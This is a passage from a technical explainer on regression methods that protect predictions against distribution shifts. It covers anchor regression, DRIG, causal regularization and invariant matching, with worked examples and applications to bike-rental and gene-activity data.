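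In an independent comparison, *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) tested stabilized regression in a case it was not designed for, where the environment changes the equation for $Y$. The comparison used 500 random simulated models, with ten predictors and five training environments of 300 rows each. The effect of some parents on $Y$ varied by up to 2 in either direction in training and by up to 10 in testing.

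Du and Xiang's method had a smaller median error than least squares, anchor regression and stabilized regression. In two variants with less variation in training, the three older methods had similar median errors, so stabilized regression had no clear advantage over least squares. Du and Xiang explain that stabilized regression's averaging fails because the response's relation to its parents changes.

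The choice of stability test could also matter here, because all variables in these models have mean zero in every environment. A test that only compares mean residuals, like the one in Pfister and colleagues' simulations, could not detect the changes. But a better test would not have made the predictions good. The empty set is still invariant in the weaker sense, because the mean of $Y$ is always zero, but it gives the same prediction for every row. To predict well, a method has to learn how the parents affect $Y$ in the new environment. Du and Xiang's method does this by using the predictors from the test environment, where the values of a child of $Y$ depend on the changed equation. The three older methods did not use this information, so the comparison shows the value of unlabelled test data as much as the weakness of stabilized regression.

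## How does anchor regression trade accuracy for protection against shifts?

Invariant causal prediction and stabilized regression are both ways to choose which predictors to use. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced, keeps all the predictors and changes their coefficients instead. The analyst sets one parameter, $\gamma$, to specify how large a shift the coefficients should withstand. This allows a compromise between pooled regression, which predicts well when little has changed, and coefficients that hold up under much larger shifts.

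Anchor regression needs an anchor $A$, an observed variable that causes differences in the data and is not caused by the other variables. The anchor is usually the environment label, coded as one column of zeros and ones per environment, but it can be continuous. Only the training data have to include it.

### The objective

Let $P_A$ be the linear projection onto the anchor, which means that $P_A Z$ is the best linear prediction of $Z$ from $A$. With all variables centred to mean zero, anchor regression chooses the coefficients

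$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big].$$

The projection splits each residual into a part that the anchor predicts and a part that it doesn't. If the anchor is an environment label, the predictable part is the mean residual of the environment. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, writes the objective for this case as

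$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2,$$

where $w_e$ is the share of rows from environment $e$, $\mu_e(b)$ is the mean residual there and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ is the variance of the residuals around that mean. The first sum measures errors among rows of the same environment. The second measures how far the predictions are too high or too low for whole environments, and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

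At $\gamma = 0$ the second sum drops out, and the method regresses $Y$ on $X$ after subtracting each environment's averages from both. Statisticians call this "partialling out" the anchor. At $\gamma = 1$ the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is pooled least squares. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the mean residual of every environment must go to zero, if any coefficients can achieve that. If several can, the method picks those with the smallest squared error.

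This limit is two-stage least squares, the standard form of instrumental-variables regression. Economists use it to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders. The method requires an instrument, a variable that affects the response only through the predictors and is unrelated to the confounders. An anchor need not meet these conditions and may affect the response or a hidden confounder directly. In that case, the limit no longer estimates a causal effect, but it still protects against certain shifts.

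Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with a model of one predictor and a hidden confounder $H$:

$$X := A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, so there are two environments. $H$ and the noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1. Within an environment, $X$ has variance 2 and its covariance with $Y$ is 4, so the slope is 2. It is too steep because $H$ raises both variables. Between the environments, the averages of $X$ and $Y$ both rise from $-1$ to $+1$, so the slope is 1. Anchor regression combines the two sources of information:

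$$b^\gamma = \frac{4 + \gamma}{2 + \gamma}.$$

The coefficient is 2 at $\gamma = 0$, 5/3 for least squares and 9/7 at $\gamma = 5$, and it approaches the causal value as $\gamma$ grows.

### Least squares on transformed data

The fit needs no special software. The analyst replaces the data by

$$\tilde X = (\mathrm{Id}-\Pi_A)X + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A X, \qquad \tilde Y = (\mathrm{Id}-\Pi_A)Y + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi_A Y,$$

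and runs ordinary least squares of $\tilde Y$ on $\tilde X$. Here $\Pi_A$ is the projection computed from the sample. With environment labels, the transformation leaves each row's deviation from its environment's average alone and multiplies the average by $\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma = 5$, the environment averages of $X$ in the example move from $\pm1$ to about $\pm2.24$. The regression therefore sees environments that differ more than the real ones did.

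If there are more predictors than rows, the lasso can replace least squares in the last step. The usual p-values and confidence intervals from the transformed regression are not valid when hidden confounders may be present.

Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, trace the anchor regression formula to the "k-class" estimators of the 1950s. Econometricians moved two-stage least squares towards ordinary least squares to reduce its large variance. Anchor regression moves the other way, from ordinary least squares towards the instrumental-variables solution, which increases error on the training data in return for robustness to distribution shifts.

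### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor shifts the variables:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + MA.$$

The matrix $B$ holds the effects of the variables on each other, and $M$ holds the effects of the anchor. In a new environment, a shift $v$ takes the place of $MA$, while $B$ and the distribution of the noise stay the same. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that for every coefficient vector $b$,

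$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] = \sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big],$$

$$C^\gamma = \{v:\; vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,M^\top\}.$$

The left side is the anchor objective and the right side is the worst-case risk over the shifts in $C^\gamma$, so minimising the anchor objective also minimises this worst-case risk.

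The symbol $\preceq$ compares the two matrices in every direction, where a direction is any weighted combination of the variables. A shift belongs to the class if, in every direction, its square is at most $\gamma$ times the average squared training shift in that direction. The training data therefore determine the possible directions, and $\sqrt\gamma$ scales the size of the shifts allowed in each. At $\gamma = 9$, shifts can be up to three times the typical size of the training shifts.

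If the training environments never differed in some direction, the class contains no shift in that direction, however large $\gamma$ is. Suppose every environment shifts $X_1$ and $X_2$ by the same amount. The fit is then not protected against a shift of $X_1$ alone, because the difference $X_1 - X_2$ never shifted in training.

The proof uses the linearity of the model, which means that the residual for given coefficients $b$ equals $w^\top(\varepsilon + v)$ for some vector $w$ that depends on $b$. Its mean square is $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2] + (w^\top v)^2$. The noise term is the first part of the anchor objective. The largest value of $(w^\top v)^2$ within the class is $\gamma$ times the average of $(w^\top MA)^2$, which is the second part.

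Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the anchor, so it has the same distribution in every environment. Londschien shows that the noise only has to be uncorrelated with the anchor. Some environments may then be noisier than others, but the theorem uses the average noise of the training data. An unusually noisy environment can therefore have an error above the stated worst case, even if its shift lies in the class the theorem covers.

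### Accuracy lost and protection gained

In the example, suppose that a new environment has $X := t + H + \varepsilon_X$. The prediction error of a coefficient $b$ is

$$Y - bX = (1-b)(t + \varepsilon_X) + (3-b)H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

and its expected square is

$$R(t) = (b-1)^2(t^2+1) + (3-b)^2 + 1.$$

Only the causal coefficient removes the dependence on $t$.

| Fit | Coefficient | $t = 0$ | $t = \pm1$ (training) | $t = 1.8$ | $t = 5$ |
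|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Of these four fits, partialling out has the smallest error for shifts of size $|t|$ below about 0.63, least squares from there to 1.48, anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ from 1.48 to 3.46, and the causal coefficient beyond that. For any $\gamma$, anchor regression and the causal coefficient have the same error at $|t| = \sqrt{2+2\gamma}$.

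Moving from $\gamma = 1$ to $\gamma = 5$ raises the error in the training environments by about 12% but lowers the worst error over all shifts up to $\sqrt5$ from 5.44 to 4.43. The causal coefficient has an error of 5 for all of these shifts. The exact value of $\gamma$ is not critical. If we knew that the shift would be 1.8, the best choice would be $\gamma = 1.8^2 = 3.24$, with an error of 4.24, but any $\gamma$ between 2 and 5 would give an error within 0.08 of that.

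The same calculation applies to the earlier model with one parent and one shifted child, where $V$ was the variance of the training shifts. Anchor regression gives that model's pooled coefficients with $V$ replaced by $\gamma V$. An analyst whose training environments differ little can therefore get the coefficients that pooled regression would have produced from more varied data.

### Rare shifts

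A single $\gamma$ scales the protection equally in all directions, which can be wasteful. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the training data come from environments that shift $X_1$ by 1 in either direction, and the other 10% from environments that shift $X_2$ by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both variables. Anchor regression needs $\gamma = 10$ to cover the rare shift of 3. This also protects against shifts of 3 in $X_1$, which shifts by only 1 in the training data, and the unnecessary protection reduces accuracy in the common environments.

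Londschien addresses this by averaging the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the method covers both kinds of training shift in the example without inflating either. For unbalanced data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of giving every environment the same weight, so that a few large ones cannot dominate the penalty.

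### How to choose γ

$\gamma$ can be interpreted without a causal model. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are jointly normal, the anchor objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error given $A$, taken over the distribution of $A$. The value of $\gamma$ for a given quantile is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Minimising the 95th percentile requires $\gamma = 3.84$, while least squares, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$, minimises roughly the 68th percentile. The chi-squared distribution appears because the mean residual given $A$ is normally distributed as $A$ varies, and the error depends on the square of that mean.

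Real data are rarely normal, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using this rule to choose $\gamma$. They recommend cross-validation:

1. Choose a quantile of the errors to minimise, such as the 90th percentile.
2. Split the data so that all rows with the same anchor level fall on the same side.
3. Fit the model on the training part for a range of values of $\gamma$, and compute the chosen quantile of the errors across the held-out levels.
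4. Average the results over several splits and pick the $\gamma$ with the smallest value.

The second step matters because a random split of the rows would put every environment on both sides of the split, so the test data would contain no new shifts. Even with the right split, the procedure only measures how much the training environments differ from each other. This is why it selected too small a $\gamma$ in the simulations of stabilized regression, where the value implied by Theorem 1 was about 100. An analyst who expects larger shifts than the data contain has to raise $\gamma$ by judgement.

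Small environments limit what a higher $\gamma$ can achieve. The average residual of an environment with $n_e$ rows contains sampling noise, and the penalty acts on this noise as well as on the true mean. Londschien shows that with many environments of equal size, even an infinite $\gamma$ has the effect of $\gamma = n_e$. If the example had many environments of 20 rows each, half shifted up and half down, the limiting coefficient would be about 1.09 instead of 1.

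### Tests on bike rentals and gene activity

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested prediction on 17,379 hourly bike rental counts from Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, after removing the effects of weekdays and holidays. Each day was a separate level of the anchor. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and computed the mean squared error for each day in the fifth.

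A higher $\gamma$ reduced the errors on the worst days and slightly increased them on the best days, as the theory predicts. The 90th percentile of the daily errors was lowest at a $\gamma$ of about 2, where it was about 10% lower than with least squares. The 10% figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the $\gamma$ that did best on the test days. The chi-squared rule gives 2.7 for this percentile, which is close to the best value. For the 5th percentile, it gives a value near zero, but the best value was 0.35.

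They also tested replication, using gene activity in 13 human tissues with more than 300 samples each. For a target gene, they ranked the other genes by how strongly they were associated with it in one tissue, then counted how many of the top genes (up to 20) also ranked at the top in another tissue. The anchors were variables that partly capture technical and biological sources of variation, including the donors' sex and several factors computed from the data.

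Rothenhäusler and colleagues based the ranking on an idea they call "anchor stability". If the coefficients at $\gamma = 0$ and in the limit of infinite $\gamma$ are equal, they are the same for every value in between. Under further conditions, these coefficients also describe causal effects, and no hidden confounder affects both the predictors and the response. In the one-predictor example, the coefficients at the two extremes are 2 and 1, and this difference reveals the confounder. For the gene data, they used a weaker version and ranked each gene by the smallest absolute value its coefficient took as $\gamma$ went from 0 to 1.

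Averaged over 200 randomly chosen target genes, this ranking replicated better across tissues than one based on the lasso with the anchors partialled out. The result does not extend to prediction. A lasso model explained 37% of the variance on average in new samples from the same tissue, but in another tissue it did slightly worse than predicting the mean. The test shows that anchors can help find recurring associations in data where those associations are too weak or variable for prediction in a new tissue.

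### Shifts in variance

The anchor penalty depends only on differences in the mean between environments. If an intervention makes a predictor more variable without changing its mean, the mean residual is zero in every environment, whatever the coefficients, so the penalty is zero and $\gamma$ has no effect.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, address this with a method they call DRIG, for "distributional robustness via invariant gradients". It compares whole prediction errors instead of mean residuals. Let $R_e(b)$ be the mean squared error in environment $e$, and let environment 0 be a reference with the weakest interventions. DRIG minimises

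$$R_0(b) + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e\,\big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big),$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. At $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares on the reference environment, and at $\gamma = 1$ it is pooled least squares. If the environments differ only by fixed shifts in the mean and the reference has no shift, DRIG is the same as anchor regression.

The guarantee has the same form as before. Let $S_e$ be the second-moment matrix of the noise in environment $e$, including any intervention. DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all new environments whose noise $v$ satisfies

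$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma\sum_e\omega_e\,(S_e - S_0).$$

The noise in each direction may therefore exceed the reference level by up to $\gamma$ times the average excess in training. Changes in variance count towards this excess as much as changes in the mean. Counting variance matters most when there are few environments. Shen and colleagues note that with two environments, anchor regression can protect against shifts in at most two dimensions, even if the interventions affected every variable. DRIG can protect in all directions if the interventions added enough variation in each one.

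Their first example has a single predictor with a causal coefficient of 2. One training environment has no intervention, and the other adds to the predictor a random amount with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so most of the change is in the variance. The formulas give the following expected squared errors:

| Fit | No shift | Shift with mean square 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.79 | 1.73 |
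| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.82 | 1.37 |
| DRIG, $\gamma = 5$ | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the large shift, DRIG's error is much closer to the causal coefficient's than anchor regression's is, and when nothing shifts, DRIG has a smaller error than the causal coefficient. But the same $\gamma$ gives different amounts of protection in the two methods. With only one predictor, anchor regression at $\gamma = 21$ would give the same coefficient as DRIG at $\gamma = 5$. DRIG has a real advantage when the mean does not shift at all, or when there are several predictors and the means shift in only a few directions.

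In a second example, the interventions also act on the response. The causal coefficient's error is then no longer constant, and DRIG clearly outperforms all the other methods. However, the test shifts were scaled-up copies of the training shifts, which matches DRIG's assumption.

DRIG also needs its reference environment to have weaker interventions than the others in every direction. If one environment disturbs $X_1$ and another disturbs $X_2$, neither qualifies. Shen and colleagues prove similar guarantees under a weaker condition, which still requires some group of environments to have clearly weaker interventions than the rest.

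### Two environments without a reference

Berarducci and colleagues remove this requirement. Their version of causal regularization uses two environments, both of which may contain interventions, and makes no assumption about how the data arose except that second moments are finite. The difference between the two prediction errors, $R_1(\beta) - R_2(\beta)$, is a quadratic function of the coefficients. Let $\beta^*$ be a point where it is flat, meaning that a small change in the coefficients affects both errors equally. The method minimises

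$$\tfrac12\big(R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)\big) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,(\beta-\beta^*)^\top G_\Delta^+\,(\beta-\beta^*).$$

The matrix $G_\Delta^+$ is the difference between the predictors' second-moment matrices in the two environments, with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. The difference has both positive and negative eigenvalues if the predictors vary more in the first environment in some directions and less in others, so taking absolute values keeps the penalty from being negative. Here $\gamma = 0$ gives pooled least squares, rather than $\gamma = 1$, and the coefficients approach $\beta^*$ as $\gamma$ grows.

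One of their examples uses the graph $X_1 \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X_2$, with causal coefficients 1 and 0. The first environment shifts $X_1$ by a random amount with mean 3, and the second shifts $X_2$ by a random amount with mean 1. Both amounts have variance 1. Causal regularization approaches the causal coefficients, but anchor regression does not, because it has only one restriction. If the environments are equally large, anchor regression settles at coefficients of about 0.82 for $X_1$ and 0.27 for $X_2$, so a strong shift of $X_2$ alone would still harm its predictions.

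For the guarantee, let $M_e$ be the second-moment matrix of the predictors and the response together. The objective equals the worst-case risk over all distributions with

$$M_e \preceq \tfrac12(M_1 + M_2) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}M_\Delta^+,$$

where $M_\Delta^+$ extends $G_\Delta^+$ to include the response. This holds without a causal or even a linear model, because the class is defined by the moments themselves. The same generality means that the theorem gives no reason to expect a new environment to fall in the class. For $\beta^*$ to equal the causal coefficients, further conditions are necessary. The mean of $Y$ given its parents must be linear and the same in all environments, as must the average product of each predictor with the causal residual, and the two environments must differ in every direction.

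Berarducci and colleagues compared causal regularization with pooled least squares on data from human retinal cells, in some of which biologists had disrupted a single gene. They predicted the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data were 11,485 cells without a targeted gene and 1,120 cells with an intervention on one of four predictor genes. The test data came from 417 other interventions. With all the training cells, pooled least squares had the smaller error in about 75% of the test environments, though mostly by small margins. With only 100 cells from each training environment, causal regularization did better in 77% of the test environments and substantially reduced some of the largest errors.

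They attribute the first result to the precision of least squares in large samples and to the many test environments that resembled the training data. By their approximate classification, 121 of the 417 environments fell in the class that least squares already covers, and the chosen $\gamma$ added 77. The guarantee does not cover the other 219, more than half. The way they chose $\gamma$ may also have contributed, since their cross-validation minimises the penalty on held-out rows rather than the prediction error. In the small samples, the penalty may have helped as much by reducing sampling error as by protecting against shifts.

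A second experiment, on the light tunnel, tested whether the method can identify causes. The response was an infrared sensor with five known direct causes among 17 candidate variables. Berarducci and colleagues fitted the model to all 1,378 pairs of 53 environments, and cross-validation chose a positive $\gamma$ in 857 of them. In those pairs, the method left out 68% of the non-causes, compared with 64% for least squares, and both methods found about 64% of the true causes. The response does not cause any of the other variables in this system, so least squares had few misleading predictors.

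## What must be true for the protection to reach an unseen environment?

The guarantees for anchor regression, regression on the parents and regression on the stable blanket each cover a class of new environments. The method can't ensure that a particular hospital belongs to that class. Training data can provide evidence against some of the assumptions that define these classes, but can't confirm them for an unobserved environment. The assumptions also differ between methods, so a model that is safe under one kind of change can fail badly under another.

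### The response keeps its own equation

Invariant causal prediction and stabilized regression require the equation for $Y$ to be the same in every environment. Anchor regression requires slightly less, since it lets the anchor shift $Y$ if it also did so in training, but the coefficients must stay fixed. A new treatment that halves the effect of low blood pressure on the risk of death would change a coefficient and so violate the assumptions of all three methods.

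If the equation already differs between training environments, the test in invariant causal prediction should reject every set of predictors, given enough data. No test on the training data can detect a change that begins only in the new environment.

Du and Xiang propose a way to predict even when the coefficients of $Y$ change. If $Y$ has a child among the predictors, the child inherits the change, so the predictors alone contain information about it. Their example is

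$$Y := aX_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_3 := Y + X_1 + \varepsilon_3,$$

where $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $a$ differs between environments. Within one environment, the best prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X) = \tfrac12(a-1)X_1 + \tfrac12X_2 + \tfrac12X_3.$$

This is no use in a new environment, because we don't know $a$ there and have no responses from which to estimate it. But we can regress $X_3$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ without any responses. The fitted value is

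$$F = \mathbb{E}(X_3 \mid X_1, X_2) = (1+a)X_1 + X_2,$$

which also depends on $a$. Using $F$ to replace the term with $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X) = \tfrac12F - X_1 + \tfrac12X_3.$$

The coefficients are now the same in every environment. Du and Xiang call such a relation the "invariant matching property". To use it, an analyst would:

1. regress $X_3$ on $X_1$ and $X_2$ separately in each training environment and save the fitted values $F$;
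2. pool the training data and regress $Y$ on $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ and $F$;
3. repeat the regression of $X_3$ in the new environment to get $F$ there, and apply the coefficients from step 2.

Suppose $a$ is $+1$ in one training environment, $-1$ in another of equal size, and 10 in the new one. With plenty of data, pooled regression on the three predictors has an expected squared error of 11.7 in the new environment, and regression on the two parents has an error of 101. The matching formula has an error of 0.5, the same as in training.

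An analyst who doesn't know the graph can't tell in advance which regression to use for $F$. Du and Xiang's algorithm therefore regresses each predictor on every subset of the others and keeps the combinations of target and subset with a small enough training error. Several combinations may work. In the example, regressing $X_2$ on $X_1$ and $X_3$ also leads to a fixed formula, but regressing $X_1$ on the other two does not, because $a$ enters that regression's coefficients nonlinearly.

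The method requires $Y$ to have at least one child, because otherwise the distribution of the predictors would not depend on $a$. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) covers several other changes. Shifts in the means of $Y$ and $X_1$ do no harm. If the noise variance of $Y$ changes, the formula above fails, because the best weight for $X_3$ depends on that variance. The simpler relation $\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_1, X_2) = F - X_1$ still holds, but it is less accurate because it uses $X_3$ only to find $a$.

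Invariant matching also depends on a stable equation for $Y$'s child, $X_3$, in place of a stable equation for $Y$ itself. If the coefficient of $X_1$ in the equation for $X_3$ rises from 1 to 2 in the new environment, the error of the matching formula rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The predictors then have the same distribution as if $a$ had risen by 1 instead, so unlabelled data can't show which equation changed.

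### Hidden confounders keep their distribution

Anchor regression allows hidden confounders, whereas invariant causal prediction and stabilized regression mostly assume there are none. The confounder itself can also shift, for example when a hospital starts to receive sicker patients and its records only partly capture severity. Even a correct causal effect then gives no protection, because the minimax theorem for causal coefficients covers only interventions on the predictors.

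Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the hidden confounder shifts by an amount $t$. They compare predictions from the true causal effect of $X$ on $Y$, least squares, partialling out the anchor, and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. The causal effect predicts worse than the other three at every value of $t$. Partialling out and least squares are slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts, but anchor regression is better for medium and large ones, and its error grows slowly.

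A simple model produces the same pattern. Let the anchor $A$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and act on the confounder:

$$H := A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X := H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

All noise variances are 1, and the causal coefficient is 1. In a new environment with $H := t + \varepsilon_H$, a coefficient $b$ has the expected squared error

$$(3-b)^2(1+t^2) + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

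| Fit | Coefficient | $t = 0$ | $t = \pm1$ (training) | $t = 3$ | $t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 1 | 5.00 | 9.00 | 41.00 | 105.00 |
| Partialling out ($\gamma = 0$) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 28.00 |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 2.33 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 7.22 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma = 5$) | 2.71 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.76 | 6.06 |
| Anchor regression ($\gamma \to \infty$) | 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

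When $H$ rises by 1, $X$ rises by 1 and $Y$ by 3, so a coefficient of 3 on $X$ predicts the change in $Y$ exactly. The causal coefficient, 1, predicts only a third of it. As $\gamma$ grows, the anchor regression coefficient approaches 3, which is right for this kind of change even though it is not the causal effect.

In this example, the failure of invariance can be detected from the training data. In an environment with anchor value $A$, the mean of $Y$ is $3A$ overall and $2x + A$ given $X = x$, so neither the empty set nor $\{X\}$ is invariant. If the confounder had never shifted in training, the failure could not have been detected from those data.

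Anchor regression does well in this example because the anchor shifted the confounder $H$ in training. In the previous section's one-predictor model, the anchor shifted $X$ instead, and the extra protection against shifts in $X$ makes anchor regression more vulnerable than least squares to shifts in $H$. If $H$ later shifts by 3, anchor regression at $\gamma = 5$, which had a coefficient of 1.29, has an error of 30.5, compared with 19.2 for least squares.

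The situation is worse if the confounder's effect on the predictors changes. Christiansen and colleagues construct a linear example in which new environments set the predictor to a multiple of the hidden variable. The training data have the same distribution whatever the scale of the hidden variable, but that scale determines the relationship between the predictor and the response after the intervention. No method can therefore learn the best coefficient from the training data, and any coefficient except the causal one can have a worst-case error arbitrarily far above the lowest possible.

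Christiansen and colleagues identify two kinds of intervention on the predictors that avoid this problem. The first completely removes the confounder's influence on the predictors, as randomising a treatment would. If the class of new environments contains at least one such intervention, no function has a smaller worst-case error than the causal function. The second, which includes shifts, leaves the confounder's contribution to the predictors unchanged. Another function may then do better than the causal one, and we can find it if the training data identify the causal function over the range of the new data.

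### The training environments vary in the right directions

Pfister and colleagues assume that some set of predictors is invariant across all environments, including unseen ones, but a test can only compare the environments in the data. Two more assumptions are needed to conclude that a set that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere. The first is faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. If it holds, a set that is invariant in training d-separates $Y$ from everything that changed between the training environments. The second is that new environments don't change anything else that the set fails to d-separate from $Y$.

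Faithfulness fails in the earlier example where every training environment shifts the parent $X_1$ by exactly twice as much as the child $X_2$. As a result, $\{X_2\}$ passes the test and predicts better than the parent. In a new environment that shifts only $X_2$, by 4, the error from predicting with $X_2$ rises from 0.67 to 7.8, while the error from predicting with $X_1$ stays at 1.

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and it becomes less likely with more environments. In small samples, however, approximate cancellation is enough to make the test give the wrong result. The second assumption is more worrying in practice. If a child of $Y$ never changed in training, it belongs to the best set that passes the test, and the data give no sign that it might change later. Collecting more rows from the same environments solves neither problem.

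Anchor regression has a similar weakness, since it protects only against shifts in directions that occurred in training. Kostin and colleagues study what is still possible when new directions appear. In their linear model, each environment $e$ adds a shift $A_e$ to the predictors:

$$X_e = A_e + \eta, \qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top}X_e + \xi.$$

The noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have the same joint distribution in every environment but may be correlated, which allows for hidden confounders. The training data determine the causal coefficients $\beta^*$ only along the directions in which the training environments shifted. In any other direction, a larger causal effect with weaker confounding can produce the same data as a smaller effect with stronger confounding.

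If new shifts stay within the old directions, this ambiguity is harmless, because all the models that fit the training data give the same worst-case risk for any choice of coefficients. If the shifts include a new direction, the models give different worst-case risks, so the training data determine only a set of possible values. Kostin and colleagues call this situation "partially identifiable" and propose minimising the largest risk in that set.

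Without some limit on $\beta^*$, that risk could be infinite, so they assume that its length is at most $C$. The quantity to minimise is then

$$R_0(\beta) + \gamma\,(\beta^S - \beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^S - \beta) + \gamma'\,\big(C_{\text{ker}} + \lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2.$$

$R_0$ is the squared error in an environment without shifts, and $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the data determine. The matrix $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes the shifts in old directions, and the columns of $R$ are the new directions. The settings $\gamma$ and $\gamma'$ limit the size of the two kinds of shift. $C_{\text{ker}}$ is the greatest possible length of the undetermined part of $\beta^*$. The last term is the added error from not knowing the causal effect in the new directions.

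Take a single predictor with variance 1 that never shifted in training. Suppose the least-squares coefficient is 1, with a residual variance of $\sigma^2$, and all we know about the causal coefficient is that it lies between −2 and 2. The quantity becomes

$$\sigma^2 + (b-1)^2 + \gamma'(2+|b|)^2.$$

With no new shift, the best coefficient is the least-squares one, $b = 1$. The best coefficient falls to 0.5 at $\gamma' = 0.2$ and is 0 from $\gamma' = 0.5$ onwards, so the model ignores the predictor. At $\gamma' = 1$, the worst-case error is $\sigma^2 + 5$ if we ignore the predictor and $\sigma^2 + 9$ if we keep the least-squares coefficient. Even with the best coefficient, the error grows with the size of the new shift, whereas in old directions the best achievable error levels off as the shifts grow.

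Kostin and colleagues tested the method on gene-activity data from single cells. They used each of 28 genes in turn as the response and the three genes most correlated with it as predictors. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which biologists had disrupted one of the three predictors. The test data contained varying shares of cells in which another predictor was disrupted.

When the test data contained no new kind of disruption, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in variance, performed best. Once some test cells had a new kind, both did worse than least squares. The method of Kostin and colleagues then did better than all three, by a margin that grew with the share of new disruptions, and its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger. This is encouraging because gene activity may not follow their linear model. But each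 model had only three predictors. An analyst with many predictors and few environments would face far more unseen directions.

Predictor data from the new environment, even without responses, allow a partial check of whether the protection applies. If the predictor averages have shifted in a direction in which the training averages never differed, the anchor regression guarantee does not apply. A shift in a direction seen in training is reassuring but not conclusive, because a change in a hidden confounder can move the predictors in the same way as a direct change to them.

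Overestimating the possible changes is also safer than underestimating them. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the true class of interventions on the predictors is smaller than the assumed one, the minimax solution for the assumed class still has a worst-case error no larger than the causal function's. If the true class contains interventions outside the assumed class, the minimax solution can do worse than the causal function, even in a linear model.

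### The fitted function holds outside the observed range

A relation can be invariant across environments and still be unknown for values outside the training data. If no training patient had a blood pressure below 50, we cannot learn from the data how risk depends on pressure below that level, even if the relation is the same in every hospital. Linear methods can still make predictions there because they assume that the same straight line continues everywhere.

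Christiansen and colleagues show that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose we know only that the causal function is continuous, and that new environments move the predictors outside the training range. Then for any prediction function and any number $c$, there is a model that fits the training distribution perfectly but in which the prediction function's worst-case error exceeds the best possible by at least $c$. This holds even if we know the causal function exactly within the training range.

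The reason is simple. Suppose that the training values of $X$ lie between −1 and 1, and that the causal function there is $f(x) = x$. The two functions

$$f_{\pm}(x) = x \pm k\max(0,\, x-1)$$

both agree with it on that range, but at $x = 3$ their values are $3 + 2k$ and $3 - 2k$. Whatever we predict at $x = 3$, the squared error relative to one of them is at least $4k^2$, and $k$ can be as large as we like.

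Extrapolation is possible if the function's values within the range determine it everywhere. This is true of linear functions and of other models with a fixed list of terms, such as polynomials of a given degree. It is also true of smooth curves that continue as straight lines beyond the range. Christiansen and colleagues make this last assumption in their method, NILE, which fits a flexible curve within the range and extends it linearly. NILE also needs an exogenous variable, similar to an anchor, to help identify the causal function despite hidden confounders.

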